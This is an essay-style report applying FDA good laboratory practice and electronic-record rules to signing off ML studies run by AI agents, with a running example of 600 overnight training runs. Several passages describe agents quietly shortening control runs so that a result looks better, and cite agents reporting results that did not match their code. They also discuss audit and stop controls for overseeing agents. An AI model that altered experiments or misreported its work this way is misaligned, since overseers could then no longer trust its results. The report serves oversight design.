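# Good laboratory practice and electronic-record rules as models for signing off research run by AI agents

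## Laboratory record rules and experiments run by AI agents

Good laboratory practice (GLP) is a set of legal rules for how laboratories plan, run, record, report and archive nonclinical safety studies, the tests in animals and cells that come before a new drug, pesticide or food additive reaches people. For products regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), these rules are in Title 21, Part 58 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 58). Another rule, 21 CFR Part 11, sets out when the FDA treats electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. Together, the two rules require a laboratory to name one person responsible for the study, approve a written plan before work starts, keep records that show who changed what, and issue a report signed by the responsible person.

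Machine-learning research has no comparable rules. For most of the field's history this mattered little, because the people who reported an experiment had usually written the code and watched it run. As of late 2026, AI agents, which are language models that plan, write code and operate software over many steps, do a large part of that work at the leading AI companies. The person who signs off on a result may therefore have seen very little of how it was produced. Regulators faced a related problem fifty years ago, when they had to judge product safety from reports of experiments they had not watched.

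### How the rules arose

At its height, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a contract laboratory in Northbrook, Illinois, performed more than a third of all toxicology testing in the United States. In April 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA investigator, examined an IBT study of the anti-inflammatory drug naproxen and thought the results unrealistic. He went to the laboratory and repeatedly found in the raw data an abbreviation he did not know, "TBD/TDA". It marked animals whose bodies had decomposed too badly to examine. Later inquiries found that staff had replaced sick test animals with healthy ones, and one witness testified that in studies of two pesticides no animal had survived the whole testing period. The FDA audited 867 IBT studies and rejected 618 of them. In October 1983 a federal jury convicted three former officials of fabricating safety tests.

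Gross could see the problem because IBT had recorded what happened to its animals and still had the sheets. Their survival was partly luck, since IBT shredded some of its internal documents in June 1977, while investigations were under way. Its president called the shredding "entirely inadvertent".

IBT was the worst case, but at Senate hearings in March 1977 FDA officials also questioned data from the drug company G. D. Searle and from another testing firm, Biometric Testing. The FDA had proposed GLP rules in November 1976. It published the final regulation on 22 December 1978, effective 20 June 1979. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984) describes earlier inspections that found problems so severe that in many instances the agency could not rely on the studies. By then the agency had come to think that the bad laboratories were the exception. Of the inspection reports it had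 evaluated since 1976, 72 percent showed few or no substantial deviations from the rules, 23 percent showed deviations that the laboratory could correct voluntarily, and 4 percent showed major ones. Those inspections all took place after the scandal broke, in laboratories that could expect a visit every two years, so they are better evidence about laboratories under scrutiny than about the industry before the scandal.

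Because of that record, the FDA reduced the paperwork it required. Its revised *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), which took effect on 5 October 1987, allowed a laboratory to put several related experiments under a single plan and loosened the schedule of internal inspections. One named person, the study director, remained responsible for the whole study.

By then the rules had spread abroad, as much because of trade as because of fraud. A chemical company that sold in ten countries did not want to run the same animal test ten times. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich industrial countries, had experts draft common Principles of GLP at the end of the 1970s. Its Council adopted them on 12 May 1981 as part of OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), and revised them in 1997. Under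 the decision, participating countries must accept each other's safety tests if the laboratory followed the Principles and the OECD's agreed test methods, but each country can interpret the results for itself. In 2019 the OECD estimated the savings at more than 309 million euros a year. Mutual acceptance is perhaps the most attractive part of the model for AI research, since it shows that strangers will rely on an experiment without repeating it when they trust the laboratory's record-keeping.

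The rules for computer records came last. Laboratories and factories were moving from paper to databases and asked the FDA what it would accept. The FDA responded on 20 March 1997 with Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). It later issued guidance narrowing when it would enforce parts of the rule, but Part 11 remains in effect.

### What each kind of record is for

GLP exists so that someone who was not present can reconstruct a study and check its report. The OECD Principles define it as a quality system for "the organisational process and the conditions" of safety studies, from planning to archiving. The definition does not cover whether the study's question is sensible or whether its test could answer it. A laboratory could plan doses too low to harm any animal, administer them as planned, record everything accurately, and comply fully with GLP while learning almost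 nothing about safety. Compliance makes that weakness easier for a reader to find, because the archived plan lists the doses. It does not guarantee good science, and nobody should expect it to in machine learning either.

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is a set of rules for making and testing medicines. While GLP covers individual studies, GMP covers ongoing production, including whether the factory made each batch by the approved process and whether the batch passed its tests. Most of the FDA's cases about data integrity, meaning the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data throughout its life, arise under GMP, including the one against the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy. Much of what is known about how record rules fail therefore comes from factories and their quality-control laboratories, where the work is more repetitive than research and the commercial pressure to release a batch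 is immediate.

Part 11 covers only when a company may use electronic versions of the records that other rules require it to keep. It applies to safety laboratories, clinical trials and manufacturing, as Huber noted in *21 CFR 11 Overview of the Final Document and its New Scope* (2005). Paper records have some built-in protection, since an erasure leaves a mark and a signature is hard to move to another page. A database entry has neither protection unless someone designs it in, so Part 11 requires safeguards such as an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted data.

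The laboratory notebook is older than all of these and rests mostly on custom. Scientists record their work in order, with dates, as they do it, so that a colleague (or the same scientist two years later) can follow it. In a regulated study, the notes may carry legal weight. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987), the text of Part 58 itself, counts worksheets, memoranda and notes as raw data if they result from original observations and a reader needs them to reconstruct and evaluate the report. The second condition excludes some notes. When the FDA revised the rule in 1987, it decided that a pathologist's interim notes are not raw data, because the pathologist keeps changing them while refining the diagnosis and because a second pathologist can re-examine the preserved slides. An AI agent also produces many interim notes, and it is much less obvious which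 of them a later reader could do without.

### What agents and people do in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging into its codebase. These figures measure activity, and both companies caution that research progress is slower than such numbers suggest.

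Agents also carry out whole research projects. In April 2026 Anthropic published one that tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and even a perfect record of the original runs would not have revealed that limit.

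The best agents now choose experiments more efficiently than human experts on problems with a clear score. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built eight machine-learning problems, ran 20 models on them and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The models and experts could only describe experiments, which the same separate coding agent then carried out on a single graphics processor (GPU) within a budget of 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

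The agents were worse at deciding whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human runs began by measuring how much the score varied from run to run, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, the number that fixes the random elements of a training run. This observation is not backed by a count, but it agrees with other work. *rTaste* (2026) cites studies in which research agents often failed to complete experiments, showed weak judgment about when evidence was sufficient, and reported results that did not match the underlying code, which a reader cannot detect from the report alone.

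People's remaining work is mostly at the start and end of a study. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Over the preceding six months, they also intervened at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping researchers. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

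Experiments accumulate quickly under this arrangement. OpenAI recorded more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, though its computing supply had also grown a great deal. When Jaffe and Sherburn let a single agent both design and code its experiments, it launched roughly three times as many training runs as when those tasks were divided, and scored its work about half as often. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start work by reviewing the experiments that agents ran overnight. The same essay describes ideas as now abundant and easy to produce, but slow and costly to validate in most fields.

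The morning reviewer may not have adequate records to review. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 percent came with public code, but only 38 percent with the seeds or execution traces that a reader needs to reproduce a run. The public releases therefore often lack provenance, the recorded chain from a result back to the data, code, settings and actions that produced it. The survey covers only what developers made public, and a company's internal logs may be far more complete.

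### One signature on 600 runs

In a hypothetical study, a company tests whether any of 20 variants of a training method improves its models. For each variant, agents train 15 models with the change (the treated runs) and 15 without it (the control runs), for a total of 600 runs. Each run logs about 2,000 events, such as a changed setting, a restart after a crash, a saved copy of the model or a computed score, so the whole study logs about 1.2 million. If a run takes an hour on one GPU, a cluster of 100 GPUs can finish the work overnight, in six hours. The agents write the code, launch the runs, analyse the scores and draft a report based on the variant that did best, and one researcher signs it.

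In this report, an agent-run study is a set of experiments that AI agents largely design, code, run or analyse. The responsible researcher signs the study and corresponds to the study director in a GLP laboratory.

Suppose four of the 15 control runs for the winning variant crashed overnight, and an agent restarted them with a shorter training schedule to finish by morning. The shortened controls score lower, which makes the variant look better than it is. The log contains every event a reader would need to notice this, but the reader would have to find them among 1.2 million events.

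A sign-off is nominal if the researcher would have given it whatever the records showed. It is substantive if it depends on what the researcher checked, so that a different finding would have led to a different decision. Suppose a researcher compares the training lengths of treated and control runs and would refuse to sign if they didn't match. That sign-off is substantive about training lengths, but it may still be nominal about whether the agents used the right data. The time spent on review doesn't determine which kind of sign-off it is. Someone who reads logs all afternoon but would have signed anyway has given a nominal sign-off, while ten minutes spent on the one comparison that could have stopped the report may be enough for a substantive one on that point.

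A signature given after a review looks the same on the page as one given without a review, with the same name and date. To tell them apart, a reader has to look at what the researcher opened, compared and sent back before signing.

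## Deciding which studies need full records

A researcher can properly check and sign for one study a month, but not every experiment that agents run overnight, so a company has to decide which experiments need full records and a considered signature. Drug regulators had to make a similar choice. GLP leaves out early exploratory research, and the FDA cut back Part 11 six years after it took effect, after complaints that it covered too much.

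### Where GLP and Part 11 stop

Section 58.1 of the GLP regulation covers nonclinical studies that "support or are intended to support" an application to the FDA for permission to test or sell a product. Under section 58.3(d), the experiments must also study a substance "prospectively" to determine its safety. That section excludes basic exploratory studies, which the FDA describes as work to find out whether a substance has any potential use, or what its physical and chemical properties are. A chemist who screens 5,000 compounds for an effect on one enzyme can therefore follow the company's own rules for keeping notes. GLP applies if the company then doses rats with the most promising compound to show the FDA that it is safe enough to try in people. The study officially begins on the day the study director signs the protocol.

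Whether a study needs full records depends on the purpose of the experiment, which the laboratory knows before it has any results. A contractor may not know the purpose, so section 58.10 requires a company that sends out part of a covered study to tell the contractor that GLP applies. An AI agent that receives one batch of runs is in much the same position, because nothing in the code shows that a safety claim will depend on the results. Someone would have to state this in the agent's instructions and in the settings of the logging software.

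Part 11 applies to electronic records that a company submits to the FDA or must keep under other rules, which the FDA calls predicate rules. For a toxicity study, the predicate rule is Part 58, which requires the raw data, and Part 11 sets the conditions for keeping those data on a computer. Part 11 does not apply to any other record, however important. A machine-learning company that copied only Part 11 would therefore have detailed standards for its records but no list of which records to keep.

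### Why the FDA narrowed Part 11

Some companies read Part 11 very broadly in its first years. In its 2003 guidance on the rule's scope, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, the FDA listed complaints that such readings restricted the use of electronic technology the rule was meant to encourage, raised costs far beyond what the agency had expected when it wrote the rule, and discouraged innovation without much benefit to public health. The guidance contains no cost figures, and at least some of the complaints came from the companies that had to pay. The FDA still found them convincing enough to withdraw a series of draft guidance documents in February 2003 and announce that it would interpret the rule narrowly.

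The agency stopped enforcing Part 11's own requirements for audit trails, keeping and copying records, and validation (showing that a computer system works as intended). It also stopped enforcing the rest of Part 11 for systems that were running before 20 August 1997, if they met certain conditions. It still enforced the limits on who could use a system, the checks that users had authority to sign or alter records, and the rules on electronic signatures. Companies still needed written policies that held people accountable for actions taken under their signatures.

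The concession on audit trails was limited because the FDA kept enforcing the predicate rules. A GLP laboratory still had to date its entries and make corrections without hiding the original entries. Beyond that, the FDA advised companies to base their decisions on a documented risk assessment. For example, validation would not be important for a word processor used only to write procedures, but an audit trail would be especially appropriate where users create, change or delete regulated records in their normal work. Agents that launch, restart and score 600 runs in a night constantly create, change or delete records in this way.

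The FDA expected to rewrite Part 11 after this review, but it never replaced the suspended requirements. eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the government's continuously updated text of the rule, still included the audit-trail requirement in August 2026. The main changes to the rule's scope since 2003 are eleven exemptions for records and signatures under food rules. The FDA still lists the 2003 guidance as final, so a temporary policy has lasted 23 years. Anyone who copies the published regulation will therefore include requirements that the FDA has not enforced as written for most of the time the rule has existed.

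Under the FDA's guidance, a company can avoid Part 11 by printing its records and working from the paper. But if its staff keep using the electronic version, the FDA may treat that version as the real record. The agency advises companies to decide in advance which version they will rely on, and to write the decision down. The same approach would work in machine learning. If a company labels a study exploratory but its managers then rely on the result to approve a model, the label should not exempt the study from full records.

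### Europe's draft line between critical and non-critical uses

European regulators have proposed a limit based on how much harm an error could do. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectors, wrote *Annex 22* as a draft addition to the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers AI in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model in a critical application must be static (it no longer changes through use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). The draft therefore bars generative AI, including large language models, from critical applications. In non-critical ones, a qualified person must ensure that the model's outputs are suitable.

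The draft applies to medicine factories, not research. If a machine-learning company adopted its wording, almost every agent-run study would count as critical, because agents that restart runs and compute scores directly affect the integrity of the data, and the company would have to stop using them. The draft is right about where the risk lies, but its wording would not help a company decide which of the studies its agents already run need full records.

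In its consultation response, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), a professional body, objected that the draft defines neither "critical" nor "direct impact". It predicted that cautious companies would treat too many uses as critical and spend effort where it did little good. ISPE also considered two categories too few and pointed to existing international guidance with three levels of impact. It asked regulators to allow generative models in critical uses where a company could justify them. Sabine Paris (2026) wrote in *European GMP Regulations* that opposition to banning particular technologies outright was one of the most significant themes of the consultation.

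Another objection is to using determinism as the test. Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, asked whether regulators were holding AI to the standard they apply to people. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, pointed out that people also give different answers to the same question on different days. Under GMP, manufacturers manage this with procedures, training and a named person who makes the decision. This is a good argument against that test, but it does not show that language models are safe in critical uses. Drapeau also noted that a supplier can change a hosted model without the user knowing, and that the draft never mentions agents.

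EMA is now reconsidering the ban. In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected a final text by the end of the year. In May, Brendan Cuddy, chair of the agency's inspectors' group, said the drafters would consider judging a model by its impact and not by whether it is deterministic (Cuddy and O'Connell, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026). For a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, the agency asked experts whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight would be enough (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*). EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication in early 2027. The text was still a consultation draft in November, so as of December 2026 the ban is a proposal that the drafters may drop.

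A use can also become critical even if nobody has changed the model. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool that rated the risk of incidents in drug factories. Each rating looked reasonable, and quality staff approved them all. Months later, a comparison by site showed that the tool had never rated an incident at one packaging site as high-risk, though some should have been. It had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and gave low ratings when it did not find words such as "sterile". The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. Similarly, a company should reconsider whether a study needs full records when someone uses its result for a new purpose.

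### Four triggers for machine learning

Machine-learning companies have no direct equivalent of an application to the FDA, so they would need to name the events that make full records necessary. The closest match to section 58.1 would be a rule requiring full records for any study whose results are cited in a report to a regulator. This rule is easy to apply because the company knows which results the report cites. How many studies it covers depends on what the law requires companies to report, and most experiments on training methods would probably never appear in such a report.

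Requiring full records for the studies behind a model's release would cover more studies. A release has a date and people who approve it, and they can list the results they relied on. But it comes late. Suppose the company in the running example trains its next model with the winning variant and only asks months later whether the evidence was sound. It may already have wasted an entire training run because of the four shortened control runs. A company may also use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, or never release it at all.

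If companies had to keep full records of the studies behind their published safety claims, outsiders could see a claim and ask for its records. But the rule would also give companies a reason to publish less, or to make claims too vague to depend on any particular study. It would work best for specific claims, such as a measured comparison of how often two named models deceive users.

The company could require full records whenever it uses a result to train the next model. Of the possible triggers, this one would apply earliest in the running example, and it covers decisions that nobody outside the company would see. Without a limit, it would also cover nearly every study, since most experiments at a company that trains models are meant to influence the next one. The company could limit it to results that someone cites as a reason for changing how it trains a model above a certain size.

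The best rule is probably to use all four triggers, but only for results that the decision or statement relies on. An experiment that only gave someone an idea would not need full records. The company would judge reliance by what people did, regardless of what they had called the study, following the FDA's approach to printed records.

A rule that covers too many studies mainly wastes people's time. If checking one run's settings, data and restarts takes ten minutes, checking a study of 600 runs takes 100 hours. A group that ran one such study every night would need about 18 full-time reviewers. Rather than hire them, a company would probably ask its existing researchers to sign, and most would do so without completing the checks.

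A rule that is too narrow lets weak results shape important decisions, as with the late release trigger. It can also hide bad news, because all four triggers apply only to results that someone wants to use. If one of the 19 losing variants made models more likely to deceive their users, nobody would cite that result to support a release. GLP partly addresses this problem in section 58.15(b). If a laboratory refuses inspection, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application, but the applicant must still submit the results wherever the law requires it. A machine-learning company needs a similar rule, under which poor records could prevent it from using a result in its favour but would never excuse it from disclosing one that counts against it.

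### Declaring a study covered after a good result

A rule that depends on a study's purpose is easy to exploit. In the running example, the agents finish and one variant is clearly ahead. The researcher then declares that the rule covers the study, writes a protocol that names this variant, and files its 30 runs. Every record in the file may be genuine, but a reader would not learn that the agents tested 19 other variants or that the researcher wrote the protocol after seeing the result. The best of 20 variants also tends to look better than it is, because luck helped it win.

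GLP makes it difficult to sign a protocol after seeing the results, because a study starts when the study director signs it, and data from before that date are visibly too early. Animal safety studies are also slow and expensive, which discourages secret rehearsals. Machine-learning experiments can be much faster and cheaper. The company's 100 GPUs can finish 30 runs in an hour. A researcher could try an experiment privately, see that it worked, then sign a protocol and repeat the experiment with the same seeds, getting almost the same result.

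One remedy is for the researcher to register the confirming run beforehand, in a time-stamped entry that names the variant, the number of runs and the result that would count as success. This prevents the researcher from declaring a run confirmatory after seeing its result, as long as someone else checks the entry's time against the cluster's log of when the runs started. It does not stop a company from registering several attempts and reporting only one. If a worthless variant has a 5 percent chance of passing each test by luck, it has about a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

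A register of all studies would expose those extra attempts. GLP laboratories already have one, called the master schedule, which the quality assurance unit keeps. The unit's staff are independent of the study. The schedule lists each study's test system (such as the kind of animal), nature, start date, current status, sponsor and study director. It is indexed by the substance under test, so all the studies of one substance appear together. A machine-learning version could have one line per variant, with the base model as the test system. The 600 runs would take up 20 lines, and a second attempt to confirm the same variant would appear next to the first.

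The machine-learning version of the master schedule would have to include more than the original, which lists only nonclinical laboratory studies as the regulation defines them. That definition leaves out exploratory work, where most of the failed attempts would be. Researchers are unlikely to register every exploratory run by hand, but the software that assigns jobs to GPUs could register each one automatically. A company could still evade the register by using other computers or by giving a variant a new name after each failure. Even an accurate and complete register would show only how many attempts there were, not whether the result is true.

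A confirming run tests the result itself. The company trains new treated and control models with new seeds, so any luck that helped the variant win the first time does not carry over. If the agents spent the night adjusting the variants to do well on one set of test questions, the confirming run also needs questions that the agents have not seen.

The draft Annex 22 bans generative models, but its rules on test data are useful here. PIC/S proposes that a company collect test data after training has finished, or set the data aside before training and log all access. The company would record which data it used for testing, when and how many times, and justify leaving any out. Staff who had seen the test data could not help train the same model, except alongside a colleague who had not seen it. A machine-learning company could apply this to agents by denying those that do exploratory work access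 to the test set used to confirm results. Drapeau points out that nobody can show that a test question was absent from a training set they cannot inspect. A company that built its own base model can search the training data, but one that licensed the model would do better to write new questions.

The fresh run is the most useful of these remedies because it produces better evidence, while registration and the register only document what happened. A fresh run still needs the register, because a company could otherwise repeat the run in secret until it succeeded. Registration takes a few minutes and prevents the company from choosing its standard of success afterwards. Some training runs are too expensive to repeat 30 times, so for those the company has to rely on the register and the original logs, and should make a more cautious claim.

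### All 600 runs or a new 30-run confirmation

The company in the running example could keep and review full records for all 600 runs. Or it could treat those runs as exploration and keep and review full records only for a new study of the winning variant, with 15 treated and 15 control runs. The figures below use the ten-minute review and assume that four in 15 runs crash in both cases, the rate seen in the winning variant's controls.

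| | All 600 runs | New 30-run confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Logged events in the covered study | 1.2 million | 60,000 |
| Extra computing | None | 30 GPU-hours |
| Time to review | 100 hours | 5 hours |
| Restarts to explain | 160 | 8 |

The confirmation runs add 5 percent to the company's computing but cut its review by 95 percent. They also give a better estimate of the improvement. Perfect records of all 600 runs would reveal the shortened controls, but the winner's score would still be inflated by the luck that made it the winner. The confirmation avoids that problem if the report gives the improvement from the new runs instead of the larger one from the first night. If control runs crash again, an agent may shorten them again, so the researcher still has to compare training lengths before signing. This is manageable with eight restarts to explain.

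The company should keep the exploratory logs even if nobody reviews them. At a kilobyte per event they take up about 1.2 gigabytes, and someone may need them later to find out why the agents preferred one variant or whether another did harm. The smaller study supports only a claim about the variant it tested. To claim that none of the 20 variants made its models less honest, the company would need full records for all 600 runs, because the claim would rely on all of them.

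## Naming one person responsible for the study

Once a company has decided that a study needs full records, it has to name someone to answer for it. Under GLP this is the study director, whom section 58.33 calls the "single point of study control". The director must be a scientist or other professional with suitable education, training or experience. He or she has overall responsibility for the study's technical conduct and for interpreting, analysing, documenting and reporting the results. In FDA's rule, the director must assure six things:

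- The protocol and any changes to it have the required approval, and staff follow it.
- Staff accurately record and verify all experimental data, including unexpected responses in the animals or other test system.
- Staff note unforeseen circumstances that may affect the study's quality when they occur, then take corrective action and document it.
- The test systems match the protocol.
- The study follows all the GLP rules that apply to it.
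- All raw data, documents, protocols, specimens and final reports go to the archive during the study or at its close.

The director doesn't have to do these things personally. In a two-year rat study, technicians weigh the animals and the director makes sure they follow the plan.

The laboratory's management must appoint the director before the study starts and promptly replace a director who can't continue. It must also make sure that people, equipment and methods are available on schedule and that staff understand their jobs. Section 58.29 requires enough staff to carry out the protocol properly and on time, so if a director has too few people to supervise the work, management has also failed in its duty.

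The rule does not allow a committee to hold the role of study director. It defines a "person" broadly enough to include companies and government agencies, but it defines the study director as "the individual" responsible for the study. The regulation doesn't explain why, but according to OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies* (1999), staff without one responsible person over them may receive conflicting instructions and carry out the plan badly. OECD bases this claim on experience and offers no data.

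### Qualifications, workload and absence

Under the OECD guidance, which TDR's *Handbook Good Laboratory Practice (GLP)* (2001) reprints in full, management decides what qualifications the study director needs for each study. Directors should have a strong technical background and skills in communication, problem solving and management. The guidance suggests that they spend time observing or working in each discipline their studies involve. Their training records should show which types of study they are competent to direct.

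A machine-learning company could copy that last requirement almost unchanged. A researcher's record might cover comparisons of training methods but not studies of whether models deceive their users. Practical experience would be harder to arrange, because agents now do much of the work that researchers used to learn from. The company might have to ask future signers to run some experiments by hand.

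Management should also look at a person's current and expected workload before assigning another study. The master schedule helps with this, and the OECD definition quoted in FDA (2004), in a chart comparing American and OECD rules, describes it as a tool for assessing workload and tracking studies. The OECD guidance sets no maximum number of studies, and OECD has no fixed list of other jobs that a director may hold. In its published answers to laboratories, it advises judging most combinations case by case, according to workload and conflicts of interest.

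A study director's absence is a bigger problem in agent-run studies than the guidance allows for. According to TDR's reprint, a director could in theory fulfil the role only by being present throughout the study. Since that is often impractical, a laboratory can move a critical phase to a better time, hand that phase to competent staff, or appoint a replacement. A returning director must find out as soon as practicable whether anyone departed from GLP in the meantime. The guidance describes replacement as important only in longer studies, on the assumption that the director of a short one will be there.

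In the running example, the whole six-hour experiment runs while the researcher is asleep. The company could keep a deputy on call, or make the agents wait for permission before certain changes. Otherwise, the researcher has to start the morning as a returning director would, by finding out what departed from the plan overnight.

If a study director leaves permanently, the replacement must review the study's compliance so far, with help from quality assurance staff. In August 2026 the OECD clarified that if a final report needs amending after its director has left the laboratory, a newly appointed director signs the amendment, which must state that the original director has left.

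### Studies at several sites

A laboratory may dose animals in one city and send their blood to another for analysis. The OECD Principles allow a principal investigator to take charge of a defined part of such a study on the director's behalf. This person must have suitable training and must tell the director about anything that could affect the study's objectives. The director relies on the principal investigator to follow the plan and the rules, but still approves the protocol, its amendments and the final report, and keeps overall responsibility for GLP compliance.

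Part 58 has no principal investigator, as FDA's *Organization & Personnel* shows by comparing the American and OECD rules. The FDA tried to add the role in August 2016, when it proposed its largest revision of GLP in decades. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Important Revisions to Good Laboratory Practices Regulations* (2016), study directors could have delegated tasks to principal investigators but not their overall responsibility. The proposal also redefined the testing facility to suit studies at several sites. *A Renewed Focus on Quality* (Church, Lee and Bourne, 2016) explains that this facility would have designated the study director.

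Most of the proposal concerned management. FDA wanted every laboratory to run a "GLP Quality System", with more duties for managers and more written procedures, including some on how to write procedures. It estimated the cost at $51.9 million a year and said it lacked the information to quantify the benefits. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, supported modernising the rules but argued for keeping the study director as the single point of control.

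Comments closed in January 2017, with 78 commenters by the count of FDA (2017), but the proposal has not become a final rule, so the old Part 58 still applies. Federal Register's *Unified Agenda* (2025) listed a GLP rule among the FDA's long-term actions. Beveridge & Diamond's *The Trump Administration's First Unified Agenda for FDA Promises Major Changes* explained, when discussing another rule on that list, that the label means publication is unlikely within 12 months. PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules, summarised an FDA notice from spring 2026 estimating that Part 58's records and reports take 300 organisations about 1.3 million hours a year. That is around 4,300 hours each, or two full-time jobs.

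### The six duties in an agent-run study

The responsible researcher could take on the same six duties, with the base model as the test system and the company's own record rules in place of GLP.

| Duty | In the running example | How the researcher can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol approved and followed | The plan fixes the training length and the number of runs | Approve it personally; use software to compare all 600 runs with it |
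| Data recorded and verified | Settings, scores and any odd behaviour by a model | Use software to log events and recompute scores; recognising odd behaviour takes expertise |
| Unforeseen circumstances noted and corrected | Crashes and restarts | Use software to list them; deciding whether they matter takes expertise |
| Test systems as specified | Every run starts from the right base model | Use software to compare the model files |
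| Rules followed | The company's record rules | Use software to find missing records; rely partly on independent staff |
| Records archived | Logs, code, saved models and the report | Use software to copy them; open a sample personally |

A person can read and approve the protocol, decide what to do about a reported problem, and open an archived file to see whether it works. Nearly everything else depends on software, because comparing the settings of 600 runs by eye would take too long, so the researcher needs some reason to trust the software. For example, a colleague could change the training length in one run's record and see whether the software detects the change. The researcher should require at least this kind of test if the agents being checked also wrote the checking program.

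A signer who understands the work less well than the agents do can't properly carry out the duties that call for expertise. Suppose an agent reports that the four control runs crashed because of a numerical error, and that shortening their training did not affect the comparison. A researcher who has never trained this kind of model can confirm that the log contains this explanation but can't tell whether it is right. The researcher would have the same problem with interpretation and analysis, which section 58.33 assigns to the director before it lists the six duties.

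Sometimes an experiment can replace the missing expertise. Rerunning the four controls at full length takes only four GPU-hours, so the researcher doesn't have to judge whether the shorter schedule mattered. To test the analysis code, the researcher can shuffle the labels "treated" and "control" among the 30 runs many times. The apparent improvement should disappear on average. This would expose code that finds an improvement whatever the data, but it wouldn't reveal the shortened controls, because it tests only the analysis.

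Such tests work best for questions with a known right answer. They help less in deciding whether the agents measured the right thing, or whether a result on small models will hold for large ones. A researcher who doesn't know enough to disagree with the agents on those points is taking their word for it.

### One scientist and five agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) gives unusually detailed evidence of what one person does when directing agents. In three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours, one scientist guided five Claude agents as they mapped how tiny crystals were packed in thin films. They used a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A lead agent coordinated four others, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next,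 and plotted the results.

The system kept every message, and language models later labelled who had proposed, decided, found or corrected each item. The scientist sent 16 to 19 percent of the messages in each session but wrote less than 1 percent of the text. Across the three sessions, the lead agent made 921 of the 1,633 recorded decisions, the scientist 557 and the other agents 155.

The scientist had more influence than that count suggests. The scientist made 51 to 55 percent of the decisions in which someone other than the proposer decided on an idea. The scientist's own ideas were also more likely than the agents' to lead to a change in the code. But 41 to 56 percent of the scientist's decisions took up an idea from the lead agent.

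Participants corrected 392 errors, of which the scientist caught 57 and fixed one. Catching some of those 57 required a person who knew what the results should look like. In one case, the scientist had asked for a minimum step of 0.01 millimetres between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, and an agent found and corrected the fault in the code. A log of settings alone would not have revealed this fault, nor would it reveal that a control run had stopped early if its settings file listed the right training length.

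The numbers are approximate. A human annotator checked 13 of the reconstructed decision chains and accepted eight, though two OpenAI models accepted 84 to 87 percent of a much larger sample. The logs contain only the errors that somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them how many went unnoticed. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that all the evidence comes from one scientist at one instrument.

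I'd also be careful about applying the synchrotron experiment to overnight computing. Its single instrument measured one sample at a time, and the scientist made at most about 11 decisions an hour. The cluster in the running example does 100 runs at once with nobody watching. The experiment is good evidence that one person can direct several agents while present, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can do so overnight.

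### The powers the role needs

The responsible researcher needs to be able to stop the runs without the agents' cooperation. At the synchrotron, the scientist could cut the agents off at once by closing the program that connected them to the instrument. The equivalent on a cluster is control over the software that assigns jobs to GPUs. Since the researcher can't use it while asleep, the software should also hold certain jobs automatically. It could let agents restart a crashed run with the same settings but hold any restart that changes the training length. Some studies would then finish late, but the researcher would learn of the four shortened controls before they ran.

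The researcher must also be free to refuse to sign the report. Under the OECD guidance, a study director signs only if satisfied that the report is a complete, true and accurate account of the study. This freedom means little if a manager can quietly find someone more willing to sign. GLP laboratories must document why they replace a director. A machine-learning company should also keep a record of any refusal and the reasons for it in the study's file, and require the next signer to read it.

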